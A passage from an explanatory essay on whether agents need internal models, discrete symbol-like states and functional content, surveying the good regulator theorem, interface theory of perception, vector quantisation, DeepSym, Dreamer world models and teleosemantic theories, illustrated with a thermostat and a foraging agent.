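An older argument seems to rule out survival without models. Conant and Ashby (1970) stated the claim in their title, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity within limits, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If they were right, every animal that kept itself alive would be a model of whatever it had to control.

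They defined a model as a mapping from the states of the system to the states of the regulator, so that the regulator behaves like a simplified version of the system. Suppose a room can be cold, mild or hot, and a controller switches on a heater when the room is cold, does nothing when it is mild and switches on a fan when it is hot. Each state of the room then has one matching response. If the room has two identical heaters and the controller chooses between them at random, it regulates the temperature just as well, but "cold" no longer has a single matching response.

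Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's proof therefore shows only that some good regulators are models, not that all must be. They prove a different theorem that covers all good regulators, but they change the definition of having a model.

The model consists of an agent and an environment that affect each other in steps. Someone chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. A regulating set R is a non-empty subset of the good set that the agent and environment never leave if they start in it. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

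A simple thermostat shows how this works. Virgo and colleagues use 19 to 25 °C as the good range for a room. Suppose the temperature rises one degree per step when the heater is on and falls one degree per step when it is off. After each step, the thermostat gets one of three readings: "cold" at 20 °C or below, "hot" at 24 °C or above, and "middle" in between. It turns the heater on after "cold", turns it off after "hot", and leaves it unchanged after "middle". Its only internal state is whether the heater is on or off.

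If the room starts at 20 °C with the heater on, it warms to 24 °C, cools to 20 °C and repeats the cycle forever. The combinations of heater state and temperature in this cycle form a regulating set. When the heater is on, the temperature is from 20 to 23 °C, and when it is off, from 21 to 24 °C.

An observer can now treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs. The interpretation map ψ assigns to each internal state x the environment states y that can accompany it in the regulating set:

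ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

The map is valid only if the beliefs change as a reasoner's would. The reasoner starts with the temperatures it considers possible, works out how the heater will change them, and discards those that conflict with the new reading. It can then forget some of what it has learned, but it must not rule out any temperature that is still possible.

| Heater | Believed temperature | After one step | If the reading is "cold" | If it is "middle" | If it is "hot" |
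|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 20–23 °C | 21–24 °C | Impossible | 21–23 °C, stays on | 24 °C, turns off |
| Off | 21–24 °C | 20–23 °C | 20 °C, turns on | 21–23 °C, stays off | Impossible |

The thermostat passes this test. For example, if the heater is on and the reading is "hot", the temperature must be exactly 24 °C. The heater then turns off, and the belief associated with "off" is that the temperature is between 21 and 24 °C. This range is wider than it could be, but it includes the correct temperature.

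Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator with a given regulating set if and only if the map built from that set gives it consistent beliefs, under which it always expects to remain in the good set. The result holds even when the agent senses only part of its environment, and when the good set concerns only the agent's own condition, such as its body temperature or energy. An observer can therefore interpret any agent that keeps itself alive as having beliefs about its surroundings. Richens and colleagues needed an agent that could pursue many goals, but this result requires only one.

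The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because it depends a good deal on the observer's choices. The observer decides what counts as the agent and what its goal is. A landlord who only wanted to keep the pipes from freezing would choose a different good set for the same thermostat. The observer also picks the regulating set. The largest one for this thermostat includes 19 to 24 °C with the heater on and 20 to 25 °C with it off, and choosing it gives vaguer beliefs without any change to the thermostat itself. Virgo and colleagues therefore say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. They do not think the choice is arbitrary, because the system's actual behaviour must fit the interpretation.

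The model may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can credit it with the belief that the door is in a position where it will stay open, but this belief never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, since each clue changes the detective's beliefs in a way that depends on what the clue was. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. Its state rules out 24 °C when the heater is on and 20 °C when it is off, but gives no other information about the temperature.

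Agents like Beer's have a model in the sense that the theorem requires, but the model may be too slight to explain anything they do. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that survival produces rich representations, and Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

It is also a poor guide to the food patch. The beliefs it describes are lists of what is possible, without probabilities, and its proof covers environments that change without randomness. Virgo and colleagues expect the proof to extend easily to environments where several outcomes are possible at each step. But the forager needs probabilities, because neither a smell nor its absence ever proves whether the patch is rich or poor. An agent whose beliefs only listed possibilities would believe "rich or poor" at every step, however much evidence it had.

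### Perception tuned to payoff

Donald Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and their colleagues accept that agents have perceptions but deny that evolution makes these match the world. *Conscious agent networks* (Fields, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) summarises the evidence. In simulated evolution, organisms that perceived only how much a thing was worth to them consistently outcompeted organisms that perceived the true structure of their environment. A related theorem gives the same result for all but a vanishingly small share of possible environments. Hoffman and his colleagues compare perception to a computer's interface, which is useful because it hides the machine's inner workings.

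The argument works only because more of something is not always better. Under Keramati and Gutkin's squared measure of drive, an agent that can overeat and has an energy deficit of d gets a reward of d² − (d − a)² from a portion of size a. An agent with a deficit of 2.5 does best with a portion of 2 or 3, while one with a deficit of 6 does best with the largest portion available, up to 6.

| Size of portion | Reward at a deficit of 2.5 | Reward at a deficit of 6 |
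|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 |

Suppose an agent has to choose between two portions of food, each equally likely to be any of the four sizes, and its senses can give only two signals. One kind of agent distinguishes small portions (1 and 2) from large ones (3 and 4), so its signal follows the amount of food. Another distinguishes medium portions (2 and 3) from extreme ones (1 and 4), so the smallest and largest give it the same signal.

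If the deficit is always 2.5, small and large portions are each worth 5 on average, so the agent that perceives size can do no better than choose at random. The agent that recognises medium portions finds at least one 75% of the time and earns 5.5 on average. If reward determines the number of offspring, its descendants will take over, even though its senses misrepresent the order of the amounts.

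This advantage depends on the need staying the same. Berke and colleagues (2022) replied to Hoffman's group by simulating perception that had to serve several independent goals. They found that perception tuned to payoff then came to resemble perception tuned to the world. The same happens to the two agents if their deficit is 2.5 half the time and 6 the other half.

| What the signal distinguishes | Average reward at 2.5 | Average reward at 6 | Overall |
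|---|---|---|---|
| Small from large | 5.0 | 26.0 | 15.5 |
| Medium from extreme | 5.5 | 23.0 | 14.3 |
| Medium from extreme at 2.5, small from large at 6 | 5.5 | 26.0 | 15.8 |
| All four sizes | 5.5 | 26.9 | 16.2 |

The agent that perceives size now does better than the one that recognises only medium portions. An agent that used both signals would do better still, because together they identify the exact size. For example, a portion that is both small and medium must be 2, and one that is both large and extreme must be 4. Enough signals about payoff, each useful for a different need, combine to give an accurate perception of the amount.

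The third row of the table shows where Hoffman's side can still object. An agent whose senses changed with its hunger would beat the one that always perceives size, while using only two signals at a time. Berke and colleagues assume that perception does not change in this way. For example, a stick looks much the same to someone who wants firewood and someone who wants a weapon. How far the assumption holds for a simulated agent depends on its design, since a network that receives its own energy level as an input can learn to process the same sensation differently when that level is low.

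The reply matters for any agent with a survival objective, because its needs change every time it eats. Even if Hoffman and his colleagues were right, that would not show that an agent can do without lasting internal states. Fields and colleagues themselves describe how to build an agent's memory, categories and planning from perceptions that need not resemble the world. A forager that perceived the patch only as "worth visiting" would still have to retain that assessment while it was away.

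## The view that symbol-like states need a discrete bottleneck or other agents to talk to

A forager that leaves the patch needs a memory, but neither prediction nor survival gives it much reason to store that memory in distinct, reusable, word-like states. Exact prediction favours a graded belief, and selection for survival favours anything that keeps the agent fed. Supporters of the third view conclude that such states need some further pressure, though they disagree about which. Some engineers force the agent's information through a discrete bottleneck. Others derive symbols from what an agent must know to chain its skills into plans, or from the need to agree on words with other agents.

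### Vector quantisation

The best-known discrete bottleneck uses vector quantisation, which rounds a graded signal to the nearest entry in a short list. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) showed in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* that a neural network can learn this list from unlabelled images, speech and video. They thought discrete states were suited to reasoning and planning, such as deciding to use an umbrella if it rains.

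Their network has an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder turns an input x, such as an image, into a vector of numbers z(x). The codebook is a list of K vectors of the same length, e₁ to e_K. The network picks the entry closest to the encoder's output:

k = the value of j that minimises ‖z(x) − eⱼ‖

A vector-quantized autoencoder passes only the selected codebook entry to the decoder, which tries to reconstruct the input. With 512 entries, each choice carries 9 bits. The model usually selects many entries for an image, one for each region.

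Training a network normally means working out how a small change in each value would alter the error. This fails at the rounding step, because a small change in z(x) usually leaves the choice of entry the same. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore work out the correction for the chosen entry and apply it to z(x) as though no rounding had taken place. The full training loss is

reconstruction error + ‖z(x) − e_k‖² + β‖z(x) − e_k‖²

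The two distance terms look alike but train different parts of the network. The first moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the second, with β set to 0.25, moves the encoder's output towards the entry. *Generative Models* (2026) describes each entry as coming to summarise a cluster of encoder outputs.

Suppose the encoder's output for the food patch is the agent's belief that the patch is rich, and the codebook has two entries. The agent sniffs once and then spends two steps out of range. Over these three steps, its beliefs are 0.727, 0.682 and 0.645 if it smelled something, and 0.222, 0.278 and 0.322 if it didn't. If the codebook entries are the averages of these two groups, 0.685 and 0.274, the agent has two signals that an observer could call "rich" and "poor", even though nobody gave it those names.

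However, rounding can change the code without any new evidence. The dividing line is halfway between the entries, at 0.479. If the agent smells nothing and then stays away, its belief rises slowly towards 0.5 and crosses this line at the twelfth step, which changes the code from "poor" to "rich".

Rounding also does not give the agent a memory, because the codes for an image describe that image and persist only if another part of the agent stores them.

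### Codes that predict the effects of actions

A code can also be used to predict what an action will do. In *DeepSym*, Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated robot arm a depth camera and a table with spheres, cubes, cups, and cylinders that stood upright or lay on their sides. The robot poked single objects from the front, the side and above. An encoder reduced the object's depth image to two binary units. A decoder used these two bits and the chosen action to predict how far the object would move and how the force at the robot's wrist would change. The error in this prediction was the only training signal.

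| Object | Usual code | Share of cases with that code |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 00 | 99.9% |
| Cube | 01 | 99.9% |
| Upright cylinder | 01 | 99.9% |
| Cylinder on its side | 10 | 93.0% |
| Cup | 11 | 100.0% |

The robot never received the objects' names. Cubes and upright cylinders look different to the camera but respond the same way to every poke, and they share a code. Size had little effect on the results of the pokes, so the code did not reflect it. When the robot began stacking objects, Ahmetoglu and colleagues froze the first encoder and trained a second one alongside it. The new encoder's single bit roughly marked whether a cup was larger than the object above it, which determines whether that object drops inside.

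Two comparisons help separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of the objective. When Ahmetoglu and colleagues trained a two-bit code to reconstruct the depth image instead of to predict effects, the same code was the most common one for every kind of object, so the bottleneck alone did not produce useful categories. They also trained a continuous bottleneck to predict effects and then divided its outputs into four clusters. This put objects in the right category 88.3 per cent of the time, against 98.5 per cent for the binary code trained to predict effects.

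The difference mattered more for planning. Ahmetoglu and colleagues turned each set of categories into rules for an ordinary planning program and gave it 20 tower-building problems. The program found a workable plan for 95 per cent of them with the binary code and 25 per cent with the clustered code, mainly because the clustered code misclassified cups. Still, the clustered code's score of 88.3 per cent shows that learning to predict effects had already separated most of the categories in the continuous network, and they acknowledge that a better clustering method might have recovered more. The experiment supports the claim that a bottleneck makes categories cleaner, but it does not show that categories need one to form.

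DeepSym also relied on its designers, who supplied the actions and added some symbols by hand so that the planner could count the objects in a tower. The objects' types were visible and never changed, so the robot had no hidden process to remember.

A code that predicts only immediate effects can omit information needed for planning. In a sliding-tile puzzle, such codes mostly recorded the position of the empty square, since a single slide changes only that square and a neighbour. The resulting plans moved the empty square to the right place about nine times in ten but were not based on the arrangement of the other tiles.

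### Categorical variables in the Dreamer agents

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model from experience and then learns to act from sequences the model generates. The model's state combines a continuous recurrent memory, like those described earlier, with a discrete code made up of 32 categorical variables, each of which can take one of 32 values.

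At every step the model estimates the categorical variables twice, once from the recurrent memory alone and once from the memory and the current image. Training pulls the two estimates together, so the memory becomes better at predicting what the image will show. The model also learns to reconstruct the image and predict the reward from the combined state.

Each estimate is a set of probabilities from which the model draws a value. At the food patch, one variable could give "rich" a probability of 0.682 before the agent sniffs again. In principle, the design can represent both a category and a degree of confidence.

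Hafner and colleagues compared these categorical variables with continuous ones on 55 Atari games. The categorical version did better on 42 games, worse on 8 and about the same on 5. They say they do not know why. One of their suggestions is that categorical variables can represent two quite different outcomes, whereas a single bell curve would spread its probability over everything in between. Another is that categorical variables suit games in which things change suddenly, as when a defeated enemy disappears.

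The source of the learning signal mattered even more. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image signal from shaping the model's state, performance fell on 51 games. Stopping the reward signal lowered performance on 22 games and raised it on 15. However, reconstruction can neglect small details. DreamerV2 did poorly at Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the ball, a single pixel, counted for too little in the reconstruction error.

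*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the successor, DreamerV3, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It keeps the same division between a recurrent state and categorical variables, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes.

This success is weaker evidence for symbols than it may seem. Thirty-two variables with 32 values each can carry 160 bits per step, which is much less than an image carries but far more than a word from a short vocabulary. Besides these categorical variables, the agent has a continuous memory, where it could keep its whole record of an absent food patch in graded form.

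### When discrete codes help an agent adapt

Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, examined where the advantage comes from. They trained agents in small grid worlds with walls or with a locked door and a key. They compared a discrete encoding of the agent's visual input, produced by vector quantisation, with two continuous encodings, one of which had mostly zero values.

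The discrete codes led to more accurate world models when the network learning the model was small. They helped particularly with rare events, such as picking up the key. With a large enough network, the differences disappeared.

Meyer and colleagues then rearranged the walls and objects every 40,000 steps in one world and every 100,000 in the other, so the agents had to keep adapting. They trained each encoder first, because the discrete one learned slowly and had led to worse performance than the other trained encoders when everything started training at once.

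| Encoding | Average reward per layout, world with walls | Average reward per layout, world with door and key |
|---|---|---|
| No separate encoder training | 28 | 14 |
| Continuous | 382 | 866 |
| Continuous, mostly zeros | 574 | 1,033 |
| Discrete | 674 | 1,324 |

Discrete codes did best in both worlds, but the continuous encoding with mostly zeros achieved about two thirds of their improvement in the first world and over a third in the second.

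Another test separates the effect of discreteness from that of format. Meyer and colleagues gave a world model the codes from one trained encoder in two formats. The first was the codebook vector. The second was a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen entry, so the third of five entries would be 00100. Both formats carry the same information and are equally discrete, but the second gave far more accurate models. They conclude that the benefit probably comes from the sparse, binary format. An agent may therefore adapt faster with such codes because they are easy for a network to learn from, whether or not the agent uses them as symbols.

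### When later learning overwrites the codes

A code is reusable only if it keeps its meaning while the agent continues to learn. In *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, Fang (2026) tested what happens when an agent with 64 codes starts to learn names for objects. A scripted teacher supplied names that were right 70 per cent of the time. Fang allowed naming errors to adjust the layer that assigns the codes.

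In four of five runs the codes collapsed, and on average only 2.2 of the 64 remained in use. With so few codes, most objects become indistinguishable, and the agent can no longer rely on anything it learned to do with the old codes. Fang tried several standard remedies, including slower learning and a bonus for using more codes. These kept between 4 and 17 codes in use, but the network named at most about 9 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 2.8 per cent for guessing.

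Fang's solution is to write-protect the codes, so that learning from language cannot change them. A separate table counts how often each name occurs with each code, and the agent uses the most frequent name. If objects with different names share a code, a clustering procedure splits it. With all these measures, the agent named 97.2 per cent of 36 objects correctly, but only 22.2 per cent without the splitting. None of 32 runs with protected codes collapsed.

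Fang concludes that language signals cannot safely enter a discrete layer, but that claim is too strong for a test of six versions of one training method with five runs each. The protected codes are also a poor example of symbols that an agent has learned. A projection that stays fixed during training assigns them, so their stability comes from the design. The splitting step also depends on the teacher's names, which are labels. The collapse is the more useful result because it shows that an agent can lose a category after learning it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing DeepSym's first encoder before training the second.

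### Symbols for planning with skills

Planning could create a need for categories even without a narrow channel. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, start from an agent that already has skills, such as walking to a patch or eating. They build symbols from the conditions under which the agent can run each skill and the states that skill leads to.

Suppose the forager can eat only when it is beside a rich patch. A plan to walk there and then eat is certain to work if the forager can start eating in every state where the walk can end. Its exact position doesn't matter for the plan, because positions that allow the same skills and lead to the same results are interchangeable. A symbol such as "can eat here" stands for the whole set of states in which the forager can start eating. If the outcome of the walk is uncertain, planning requires the probability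 that it ends inside this set. For a forager that returns one step after its first smell, that probability is 0.682.

This gives a better reason for discreteness than a channel whose size the designer chose. A category is useful because it determines which skill can come next. Ozturkcu, Ugur and Oztop report in *High-level representations through unconstrained sensorimotor learning* that Konidaris and colleagues applied the approach to a physical robot as well as to simulations.

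The approach doesn't fully explain how an agent could acquire symbols unaided. Part of the discreteness comes from the skills, because someone has already divided the agent's behaviour into a short list. Ahmetoglu and colleagues point out that the symbols describe the state of the whole environment, so they don't carry over directly to a new one. Later work addressed this by describing the world from the agent's own position. A forager away from the patch also can't see whether the condition for eating holds there, so it still needs a memory of the hidden process to use the symbol.

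### Agreeing on words with other agents

Tadahiro Taniguchi, a roboticist, argues that full symbols need a community. Taniguchi (2024), *Collective predictive coding hypothesis*, proposes that a group of agents develops a shared language because it helps them jointly predict what they sense, much as a single brain develops internal states to predict its own input. Taniguchi grants that an agent can learn an object's physical properties on its own by interacting with the object, but holds that it can't learn the meaning of a linguistic sign that way.

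The agents can agree on words through a naming game. Two agents attend to the same object, and one proposes a word that fits its own perception. The second agent always accepts the word if it explains what that agent perceives better than its current word does. If the proposed word makes the second agent's perception only 0.4 times as probable as the current word does, the agent accepts it 40 per cent of the time. Neither agent needs access to the other's internal states.

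Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, explain why a shared object gives the agents something to agree about. At the food patch, each of two foragers with no prior information smells something with probability 0.55. Both would smell something 30 per cent of the time at unrelated patches, but 36.5 per cent of the time at the same patch, because its condition affects them both. If the world consists of distinct categories, the category can account for some or all of this correlation, which makes it a natural candidate for a shared word.

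In a simulation with 256 objects from four categories, agents that played the naming game recovered the categories better than agents in the comparison conditions. But the designers built the categories into the world and gave each agent private clusters from the start. The model is a better explanation of how agents could coordinate categories than of why an agent's states would become discrete.

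Agents can communicate successfully without each forming a general symbol. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of simulated foragers that could send each other one of four signals per step. Each forager saw only part of what the pair needed to know, such as the value of one of two items. The pairs learned from reward alone and succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Yet an agent paired with a copy of itself failed, apparently because it had learned to interpret its partner's signals but not its own. As a remedy, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues proposed training agents with more partners or with themselves. Communication may thus favour reusable signs, but how strongly depends on which partners an agent has.

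### Whether a bottleneck builds in the discreteness

An obvious objection is that a network with a discrete bottleneck produces discrete states because it can't produce any others. Ozturkcu and colleagues similarly complain that earlier research on symbols in robots always included design choices that favoured high-level representations.

They therefore trained a simulated robot without such a bottleneck to stand up from a squat, rewarding it for height. By the end of training, the activity patterns of its 32 hidden neurons formed three clusters over the whole movement, down from about ten, and about five in each phase. This is weak evidence of symbols, because three was the fewest clusters their method could return. The clusters also group neurons that behave alike over time, which does not show that the network as a whole moves between a few distinct states.

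Defenders of bottlenecks reply that the designer fixes the number of codes but not what they represent. DeepSym supports this. Its two-bit code sorted objects by their behaviour when trained to predict effects, but mostly failed to do so when trained to reconstruct images. Even the number of bits came from a search that added units until the predictions stopped improving noticeably.

In another example, Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network with 128 codes on raw speech recordings, without labels for phonemes, or speech sounds. They then matched each code to the phoneme that most often accompanied it. This matching gave the correct one of 41 phonemes 49.3 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for random codes. It was still wrong about half the time, however, and the researchers needed labels to find out what the codes tracked.

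The reply answers the objection that the designer chose the categories, but the designer still made the states discrete. Showing that a bottleneck is unnecessary would require an agent that developed distinct states without one. Nakajima's maze agents come close, because they had neither a bottleneck nor a partner and still came to respond consistently to each token. But their task presented two tokens and rewarded two turns, so their environment was already divided into distinct cases, unlike the food patch's fading odds.

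## The view that a state refers only if it has a function for the agent

A code at the food patch could have two settings as distinct as words, and it could still be unclear what the code is about. An observer might call the settings "rich" and "poor", but "smell" and "no smell" could fit the agent's record just as well. Supporters of the fourth view think what the code is about depends on its function, which is what selection or training shaped it to do. Some go further and hold that only an agent with something to lose can have states that are about anything.

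### Why correlation is too little

Smoke carries information about fire because the two usually occur together. If a machine blows smoke across a stage, someone in the audience may wrongly believe that there is a fire, but the smoke itself isn't mistaken. The philosopher Fred Dretske made this point precise with a relation he called indicating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), an event indicates a condition only if the condition holds and the event, against a suitable background, makes it certain. There can therefore be no false indication. The relation is also too strict for the food patch, where a smell raises the probability of "rich" only to 0.727.

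A looser, statistical notion of information does not supply a standard of error either. If the patch is as likely to be rich as not, one sniff gives an average of 0.19 bits about it. If a memory unit goes up after a smell and down otherwise, and the agent eats when the unit is up, the patch is rich 73 per cent of the times the agent eats. If someone rewires the unit after training so that it goes down after a smell and up otherwise, it still carries 0.19 bits, but the patch is rich only 22 per cent of the times the agent eats. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of a person in prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right although their visual activity carries as much information as before.

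Defining a state's content by correlation also makes that content too broad. Suppose a state means whatever causes it. If cats usually cause the state but a small fox sometimes does too, the state means "cat or small fox", and the agent makes no mistake when a fox causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

Teleosemantics, the best-known response, starts from biological function, which an organ can have even when it fails to perform it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, because selection favoured earlier glands for doing so. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On this view, the crossed wires produce errors because training had shaped the agent to eat in response to a unit whose activity rose with the smell.

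Ruth Millikan puts more weight on how a system uses its states. One part of the system produces a state, and another part, the consumer, acts on it. The state is about the condition that explains the consumer's success on the occasions that led selection or learning to preserve it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, for example, nearby beavers dive. The splash means danger because diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger, and it can still mean danger even if many splashes are false alarms. Millikan's account fits the food patch example better than strict indication does, because the smell can come from a poor patch.

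Several supporters of teleosemantics accept learning as a source of functions. Training keeps the connections that reduce error or increase reward, so it could give functions to the states of an artificial network too.

### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose selection favoured this habit because such things were usually flies, and flies were food. The frog's internal signal could then mean "small, dark, moving thing", "fly" or "food", and whether the signal is correct in an unusual case depends on which of these it means.

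| What passes the frog | If the signal means "small, dark, moving thing" | If it means "fly" | If it means "frog food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic pellet on a thread | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Edible beetle | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Fly with no food value | Right | Right | Wrong |

On Millikan's theory, the frog's state represents "frog food", because only food kept earlier frogs alive. Karen Neander favours "small, dark, moving thing". The frog's eyes and brain respond to those features and can't detect nutrition, so they can't have been selected for detecting it. Manolo Martínez favours "fly", because being a fly explains why the visible features and the food value go together.

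Each answer has a consequence that is hard to accept. Neander has to accept that a frog snapping at a pellet makes no perceptual mistake, although a brain-damaged frog attacking an experimenter's hand does. Paul Pietroski challenged Millikan's answer by imagining the kimu, creatures that climb a hill each morning because they enjoy seeing red, and so happen to escape predators in the valley. Selection favoured their response to red only because it kept them away from the predators. Millikan's theory therefore implies that the state means "no predators here", even though the kimu would willingly join a crowd of predators that had a red flag among them. Millikan accepts this implication.

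Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, see no harm in leaving the content of the frog's mental state unsettled. *How Frogs See the World* proposes choosing the content that best fits scientific explanations of the animal's behaviour, instead of relying on intuition. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga also ties content to explanation and argues that earlier solutions fail.

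The forager is an easier case than the frog in one respect, because a rich patch makes a smell more likely, whereas a fly's food value doesn't make it dark or make it move. By Neander's reasoning, selection could favour responding to the smell as a means of responding to the patch, which would make the forager's state about the patch. Millikan's reasoning gives the state almost the same content, since a rich patch is one with food.

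Dretske suggested another way a state could refer to a thing rather than to the cue that signals it. If a creature can keep learning new signs of the same thing, its state doesn't depend on any fixed list of signs. If the forager learned to recognise rich patches by colour, and later by sound, its state would be a better candidate for being about the patch. Reusing the state with new cues would then be evidence about what it refers to, as well as a useful ability. Whether this fully works is controversial, because at any moment the cues the agent has learned still form a list, such as "smell or colour", and the state might refer to that instead.

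### Content that explains success

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory begins with what a system achieves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the system must produce an outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival must normally have stabilised that outcome. The system must also produce the outcome through internal parts whose relations to the world it can exploit. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the requirement for varied inputs, but one that also responds to light just meets it. Some critics think this standard is too low.

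For a forager with a survival objective, the outcome is getting food from many starting positions and energy levels. Its trips succeed because its memory correlates with the patch, and a misleading smell explains a wasted trip. The memory is about the patch because that content helps explain these successes and failures.

The case is less clear when the agent is trained to predict. Training then stabilises accurate forecasts of smell, and the memory correlates with both the next smell and the patch. If a poor patch happens to give off a smell, an ideal predictor returning one step later will assign a probability of 0.641 to another smell. That is the best forecast available, so the predictor has performed its function. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, raises the same difficulty for language models, which may seem to misrepresent the world while doing well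 at predicting text.

A defender of the first view could answer that the memory is about the patch because the patch explains why the forecasts succeed. But the memory's correlation with future smells could also be enough to explain that success. Two agents could therefore have memories with identical values but different functions, one for forecasting smells and the other for finding food, and a probe would give the same reading for both.

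The emphasis on history has another odd consequence. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person. Since Swampman has no history of selection or learning, standard teleosemantics implies that his brain states are about nothing. It likewise implies that a network whose random initial connections happen to track the food patch does not represent the patch.

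Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss Shea's reply that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but would acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. The lucky network's memory could likewise become about the patch once feedback had stabilised its use. If the network's connections already worked well, they might not change in the process, so an experimenter who examined only the network could not tell whether its memory had become about the patch.

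The function of such states also does not explain how they first form. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics assigns content within a system that already uses its states in an organised way, and so presupposes the organisation that an account of their origin has to explain. The theory can help us decide whether an agent's memory refers to the patch, but we have to look at the agent's training to explain why it has that memory.

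### Representing by shared structure

A map represents a town partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. On structural accounts, a set of internal states similarly represents a set of conditions when the relations among the states match those among the conditions in a way that the system can use.

Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, combine this with Millikan's theory. They consider a brain made of layers, each of which predicts the activity of the layer below and receives an error signal when the prediction is wrong. The internal model as a whole gets its content by resembling the causes and probabilities in the world, while the signals passed between layers get theirs from how the layers use them. In their example, someone wakes at night and takes a pile of clothes for a sinister figure. The mistaken prediction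 is about a figure. When the person turns on the light, the error signal is about the gap between that prediction and what is there.

A memory that fades by a factor of 0.8 per step has the same dynamics as the food patch. The memory changes as the odds do, so the two are correlated over time and not just at one moment. But many other things share that structure, including the box in Wu and colleagues' foraging model, which has the same factor. The resemblance therefore can't make the memory about the patch instead of the box. Only the agent's connection to one of them, or its use of the memory to visit one of them, could do that.

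An agent's internal structure may not represent its surroundings at all. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 109 neurons from a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, that was kept from moving. The neurons still went through organised cycles, and each of seven movement states, such as crawling forward or turning, had its own largely separate region of activity. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret this as a minimal model of the worm's own movements, not of its environment.

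### Harding's criteria for neural networks

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these philosophical ideas into conditions that researchers can check. Harding divides a network at a chosen point. The part before it turns an input into a pattern of activity, and the part after it turns the pattern into an output. The pattern represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

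- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding imagines a language model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. For this to explain the error, the model's activity must carry information about parts of speech, later layers must use that information, and the activity must wrongly represent "waltzes" as a verb.

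Harding counts a pattern as incorrect when it leads the rest of the network to treat the input as having a property that it lacks. At the food patch, the pattern produced by a poor patch's smell would be incorrect if it made the forager act as though the patch were rich. Nothing in the agent has to malfunction for this to happen, because the smell itself can be misleading. Some supporters of teleosemantics would not call this misrepresentation, because on their stricter view a sensory system that responds to a smell as it should has made no error.

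The criteria are practical because the task defines success, so applying them requires no research into evolutionary history. But someone has to specify the task, and success at forecasting smells differs from success at finding food. A memory could also meet all three criteria for both "rich patch" and "recent smell". Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for theories of representation, not as a complete definition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a requirement for a good theory of content, not as what determines the content.

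### Whether something must be at stake

Enactive philosophers and scientists, who see mind as continuous with life, think that a function specified by an engineer is not enough to give a state meaning. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, argue that a state means something to a system only if the system has needs of its own. A living thing consists of processes that keep one another going, and it falls apart if they stop. It therefore has a standard of good and bad that does not depend on an observer. For example, a bacterium does better by that standard when it swims towards nutrients.

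Kiverstein and colleagues use this requirement to distinguish an agent's own models from those that exist only in an observer's description. They accept that an observer can describe a swinging pendulum or a Watt governor as having a model, but neither device actively changes its relation to its surroundings to protect itself. Since it is hard to build a machine that physically produces itself, they favour robots with self-sustaining patterns of sensing and movement, similar to habits. The robot's norm would then be to keep the pattern going. They think mathematical models of inference could help design such agents, though critics doubt that the mathematics fits living things.

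van Hateren's theory derives reference from reproduction. An organism has a true fitness, its expected rate of reproduction, and forms an internal estimate of it. When the estimate is low, the organism makes larger random changes to its structure or behaviour. When the estimate is high, it changes little. Most random changes fail, but the few that succeed can spread quickly because reproduction multiplies them.

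Van Hateren argues that the estimate is about fitness because lineages whose estimates had nothing to do with fitness would probably have died out. The estimate's components get their aboutness from the whole. A component that tracks food, for example, is about food because food contributes to fitness. The theory also allows for error, since the estimate may leave out something important, measure it badly, or include something irrelevant that the organism treats as a danger.

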